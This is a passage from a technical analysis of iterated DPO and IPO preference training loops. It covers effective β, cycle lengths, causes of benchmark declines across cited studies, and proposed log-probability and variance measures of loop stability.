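| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | 1 | About 0.5 | 2.5 to 40 | None; the newest model always wins | 4 or more | Trait grows | "Lucky" trait grows with 80 or more pairs |

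Wang and colleagues score responses relative to the initial model, but their algorithm passes the current model to the DPO loss, so it is unclear which one served as the reference in training. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.01 or 0.1 by tuning for each method and model, so β is either 100 or 10. They also mixed old labeled pairs into the DICE batches, so λ is approximate for DICE.

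No convergence condition holds at α = 1 for any positive β, yet most runs at that setting improved for at least one round, and several for two or three. In the run on fixed pairs, however, Zephyr's win rate fell to less than half its starting value, even though exact training would have returned the same policy in both rounds.

### Improving without settling

The first mismatch is smaller than it appears, because the conditions concern whether the policy stops changing. A policy that keeps improving violates them even as its scores rise. For example, with a fixed Bradley-Terry judge and α = 1, exact DPO concentrates the policy on the response the judge rates highest, and the theory predicts no decline in that judge's scores.

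Cycles don't prevent early gains either. When α = λ = 1, an exact IPO round shifts probability toward the responses that do best against the current policy. The new policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons with the old one, whatever the judge's preferences.

### How far a round really moves the policy

The exact theory is much less accurate about speed. When the labels were clean, Fu and Xue's first-round model won 58.2% of comparisons with its starting model. Suppose the judge's Bradley-Terry scores for the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge then prefers the higher-scoring of two responses about 72% of the time. An exact DPO round raises the average score by β, so β = 10 would give a win rate above 99.9%. A win rate of 58.2% would require a β of only about 0.44.

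This smaller number is the effective β. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the effective β is about 1.4. The estimate is rough, partly because humans labeled the pairs in that round while GPT-4.1-nano judged the result. Even so, the round seems to have moved the model only about 4% to 14% of the way to the exact solution.

Short training explains much of this. Fu and Xue's first round had only 1,500 updates, at a very small learning rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues used 300 updates per round at the same peak rate. Roe and colleagues used batches of 2, so a cycle with 40 to 160 pairs had 20 to 80 updates.

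The nominal β may hardly matter early in a round. When the margin h is small compared with β, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to h is close to −1/(2β) for every pair. Fu and Xue used the AdamW optimizer, as did Wang and colleagues. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels this common factor, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far the model moves. The nominal β starts to matter once some margins are comparable to it and the loss flattens.

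Developers could estimate the effective β from the reward margin, h/β, which DPO training code usually logs. At the exact solution for a Bradley-Terry judge, this margin would equal the log-odds of the judge's preference. Suppose the judge prefers the winner 80% of the time, so the log-odds are 1.39, and the logged margin on held-out pairs is 0.1. The margin is then about 7% of its value at the exact solution, so a nominal β of 10 has an effective value of about 0.7. This estimate requires several judgments per pair, because the log-odds can't be determined from a single label.

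Wang and colleagues also tested limiting the step directly. They kept the model's own labels but added a squared penalty on the difference between the winner's and the loser's probability ratios to the reference. In the second self-judged round, Llama-2's average fell from 48.40% to 48.08% with the penalty, compared with a drop of about 8 points without it. Poor labels therefore lowered the average much less when each round moved the model less.

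### New prompts and shared weights

The exact theory treats each prompt separately and applies the same preference matrix to it in every round. Wang and colleagues instead divided about 21,000 prompts among the rounds, using each prompt only once. Training in one round could still affect the responses written in the next because all prompts share the same weights. If the model stored separate probabilities for each prompt, this setup would have no feedback loop.

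Sharing weights across prompts also makes steady drift in a common feature, such as response length, more likely than oscillation. A cycle among three answers to one prompt usually doesn't recur on other prompts, so the effects of such cycles largely cancel over thousands of prompts. The exception is when the judge's preferences about common features are cyclic.

*COMAL* (2024), a study of methods for reaching a Nash equilibrium, reports this kind of drift. It divided its prompts into six subsets and used one per iteration. Iterated IPO improved fastest at first, but after the first pass through the prompts it fell behind the other methods and its responses rapidly grew longer. *COMAL* attributes this to the instability of iterated IPO. However, the prompts also began repeating at that point, so overfitting to them could have contributed.

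### How long a cycle would take

The eigenvalues that Chen and colleagues derive for the symmetric three-response cycle also determine its length. Near the uniform policy, each IPO round turns the departure from uniform by an angle

$$\varphi=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\beta\lambda a}{\sqrt3\,\alpha}\right)$$

and a full cycle takes 360°/φ rounds. For DPO, the fraction is four times as large. With α = λ = 1, β = 10 and a = 0.1, so that each response beats the next 60% of the time, the angle is 30° for IPO and about 67° for DPO. The table uses the same α, λ and a.

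| Effective β | IPO cycle | Rounds for an IPO departure to double | DPO cycle | Rounds for a DPO departure to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 rounds | 5 | 5.4 rounds | Less than 1 |
| 1 | 109 rounds | 416 | 28 rounds | 27 |
| 0.5 | 218 rounds | About 1,700 | 55 rounds | 105 |

Even at the full nominal β, three rounds cover only a quarter of the IPO cycle and just over half of the DPO cycle. During a DPO cycle of this length, a benchmark score could rise for two or three rounds and then fall. Fu and Xue's run with 10% flipped labels and both DICE runs show this pattern, but a policy that moved steadily past the best point would also produce it.

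A cycle is an unlikely cause of Fu and Xue's third-round decline, because at their effective β it would take more than three rounds. In the table's setting, a DPO cycle would last 62 rounds at an effective β of 0.44 and 20 rounds at 1.4. Even if each response always beat the next, a cycle would take about 13 rounds at 0.44 and 6 at 1.4. Random label flips would also have weakened any cycle in the judge's preferences, yet the score fell with 10% of labels flipped and not with clean labels.

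The five-round run by Wang and colleagues doesn't fit a fast cycle well either. In the linearized DPO loop at β = 10 and a = 0.1, a score can fall at most three times in a row. Llama-3's average fell four times in a row, by a larger amount each time. A slower cycle could produce a longer run of declines. The theory also assumes a fixed judge, so it applies only loosely when the model judges itself.

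*COMAL* reports much longer runs, with its own method and INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) trained for up to 42 iterations, long enough for a 12-round cycle to repeat three times. With the weaker of two regularization settings, INPO improved little and even declined slightly between iterations 12 and 24. *COMAL* suggests that INPO had begun to converge, overfit or both. It compared checkpoints with the best models from seven algorithms, which should reveal more than comparing them with a single baseline. Cycles on different prompts could still cancel out in the average, however.

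A flat score does not prove convergence, because the model may never generate the responses that would change it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a problem in which INPO stays well short of the equilibrium until it has made on the order of e^(β/4) comparisons. That is about 12 at β = 10 and about 70 billion at β = 100, one of the two values Chen, Liu and colleagues tried. The example is a worst case, and ordinary prompts may be much easier.

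### Other causes of a measured drop

Zephyr declined when trained on fixed pairs, without any feedback from its own outputs. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran that experiment with and without updating the reference model after each round. After two rounds, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate was 4.96% without updates and 4.58% with them. Updating the reference made little difference, so overfitting is the more likely cause. Llama-3's win rate instead rose from 18.20% to 21.04% without updates and 22.50% with them. Training on self-generated data delayed Zephyr's drop until the third round.

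Training on fixed pairs for the same number of updates is therefore a useful control. If the model declines just as much, the loop is not needed to explain the drop.

Judge error is harder to isolate because the judge affects both the labels and the next model's responses. When Chen, Liu and colleagues checked 500 pairs from DICE's first round, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8%. If the other 30% were random mistakes, they would have the same effect under IPO as cutting β by about 60%. Mistakes that consistently favor one feature could make the model worse. Relabeling the same responses with a more accurate judge, then repeating the round from the same weights, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses. Fu and Xue's clean and flipped runs are similar to this test, but their models wrote different responses after the first round.

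If longer responses explain a drop in the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate should hold steady or rise. It did in Zhou and colleagues' self-judged Mistral run. In the third round of DICE, however, the raw win rate fell from 30.99% to 26.18% for Llama-3 and from 20.16% to 15.30% for Zephyr, so a bias toward length cannot be the main explanation there.

Small drops may be noise. Wang and colleagues repeated Llama-3's first self-judged round with the DPO loss multiplied by 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the averages were 81.29%, 80.62% and 80.99%. A constant multiplier should make little difference under AdamW, and the averages follow no clear order, so their 0.67-point spread gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. The second round's drop of 0.28 points is within this spread, but the last two drops, of 3.8 and 7.0 points, are far larger.

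Tuning can also make a later round look worse than it is. Chen, Liu and colleagues chose β and the share of old data by AlpacaEval 2 score, so the reported peaks may be partly due to luck that is unlikely to recur in the next round. Luck alone is unlikely to explain third-round drops of nearly 7 points, but it could more easily explain the small declines when Zephyr judged itself with a prompt, from 15.36% to 14.14% and then 13.95%.

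Repeated training runs give a better estimate of the noise. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports three runs per method, with standard deviations for each round. The performance of XPO, a version of DPO with an added exploration term, fell in the second round and recovered in the third. A study that stopped after two rounds would have reported a decline. INPO's score on Arena-Hard fell in the third round, and it would take further rounds to tell whether it would also have recovered.

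Reused prompts and flaws in the judge can produce similar declines. In *BideDPO* (2025), which applies iterated DPO to image generation, the model improved for three rounds and declined slightly in the fourth. The paper suggests that the model had begun to fit the quirks of its automated scorer and that its self-generated data had become narrower. Scoring the model on both training prompts and new ones would help distinguish the effects of reused prompts from those of a flawed judge. Memorized prompts should create a gap between the two sets of scores, while a scorer's quirks should affect both. An independent judge would then show whether the scorer was overrating the responses.

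### Measuring stability in a real pipeline

Benchmark scores are too noisy for measuring how fast a loop settles. On the log-odds scale, the win rates from Fu and Xue's clean-label run rose by 0.33, 0.16 and 0.08. Each gain is about half the one before, as in a loop with a contraction factor of 0.5. But with 1,000 test prompts, each log-odds value has a standard error of about 0.065. The last gain could easily be zero, so these gains are weak evidence about the true factor.

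Log-probabilities are more informative. Developers could collect responses to a fixed set of prompts from several rounds. For every model, they would record each response's log-probability minus the average for its prompt. Subtracting one model's list from its successor's gives the policy change for that round. The ratio of the sizes of two successive changes shows whether the loop is slowing down, and the cosine of the angle between them shows whether it is changing direction.

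| Behavior in the idealized loop | Ratio of successive changes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same push every round, partly anchored reference | α | 1 |
| Same push every round, latest model as reference | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability as reward, latest model as reference | 1 + effective β | 1 |
| DPO cycle, a = 0.1, effective β = 10 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| DPO cycle, a = 0.1, effective β = 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Random drift from sampling noise | About 1 | About 0 |

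Both cycles in the table assume α = λ = 1. Three rounds give three changes and two comparisons between consecutive changes, which could reveal a fast cycle before the benchmark scores do. A slow cycle would look almost the same as a steady push in one direction. Long responses can dominate the result because their log-probabilities tend to change more. Developers should therefore check short and long responses separately.

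Developers could test more directly whether the loop is a contraction by training two slightly different models from the same checkpoint, then running the same loop on both with the same prompts and random seeds. If the loop is a contraction, the distance between the two policies should shrink until sampling noise dominates. A growing distance would mean that the loop amplifies small differences. One pair of models tests only one direction of change, so several pairs would be better.

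Repeated runs can provide similar information. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, separate a retrained model's error into sampling error from the newest batch and error inherited from earlier rounds. For a single parameter whose errors are multiplied by ρ each round, the variance across runs follows

$$v_{t+1}=s^2+\rho^2 v_t$$

where s² is the variance that one batch adds. If all runs start from the same model, the variance after three rounds is 1.3 times the first-round variance at ρ = 0.5, 3 times at ρ = 1 and 21 times at ρ = 2. Three runs are too few to measure this well, since a standard deviation estimated from three values is uncertain by about half.

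Gao and colleagues also estimate how sensitive the data are to the model by deploying slightly perturbed models and using score matching to learn how the log-density of the data changes with the parameters. This step would be easier in iterated DPO if the judge and reference were fixed and the current model wrote every response. The required gradient would then be the sum of the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. The method would still need to invert a huge matrix of second derivatives, and it assumes strong convexity, which neural networks lack.

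Measuring entropy on the same fixed prompts would show whether a loop that is slowing down is also losing variety. The average of −log π(y | x) over responses sampled from the model estimates this entropy. Longer responses usually have higher total entropy, so developers should also report entropy per token, because growing length could otherwise hide a loss of variety.

It is unclear whether anyone has estimated the sensitivity or contraction factor of iterated DPO on a trained language model. Gao and colleagues tested their method on a router whose choices determine which language-model responses it later learns from. Chen and colleagues simulated policies over four responses.

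Wang and colleagues made the closest measurement, comparing how successive models rank the same responses by implicit reward. In plain self-rewarding training, the models from the first and second self-judged rounds ranked only 46% of pairs in the same order, slightly below the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. They agreed on both the best and the worst of five responses for 12% of prompts, compared with 5% by chance. With *CREAM*'s consistency correction, these figures were 92% and 59%.

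In the longer *CREAM* run, agreement between successive models was 92%, then 87%, 89% and 81%. If the responses remain equally easy to rank, agreement should grow as a loop approaches a stable policy. The drop to 81% suggests that the loop had not settled. It could also mean that the responses had become more alike, which would make their rankings less consistent even if the policy had almost stopped changing.
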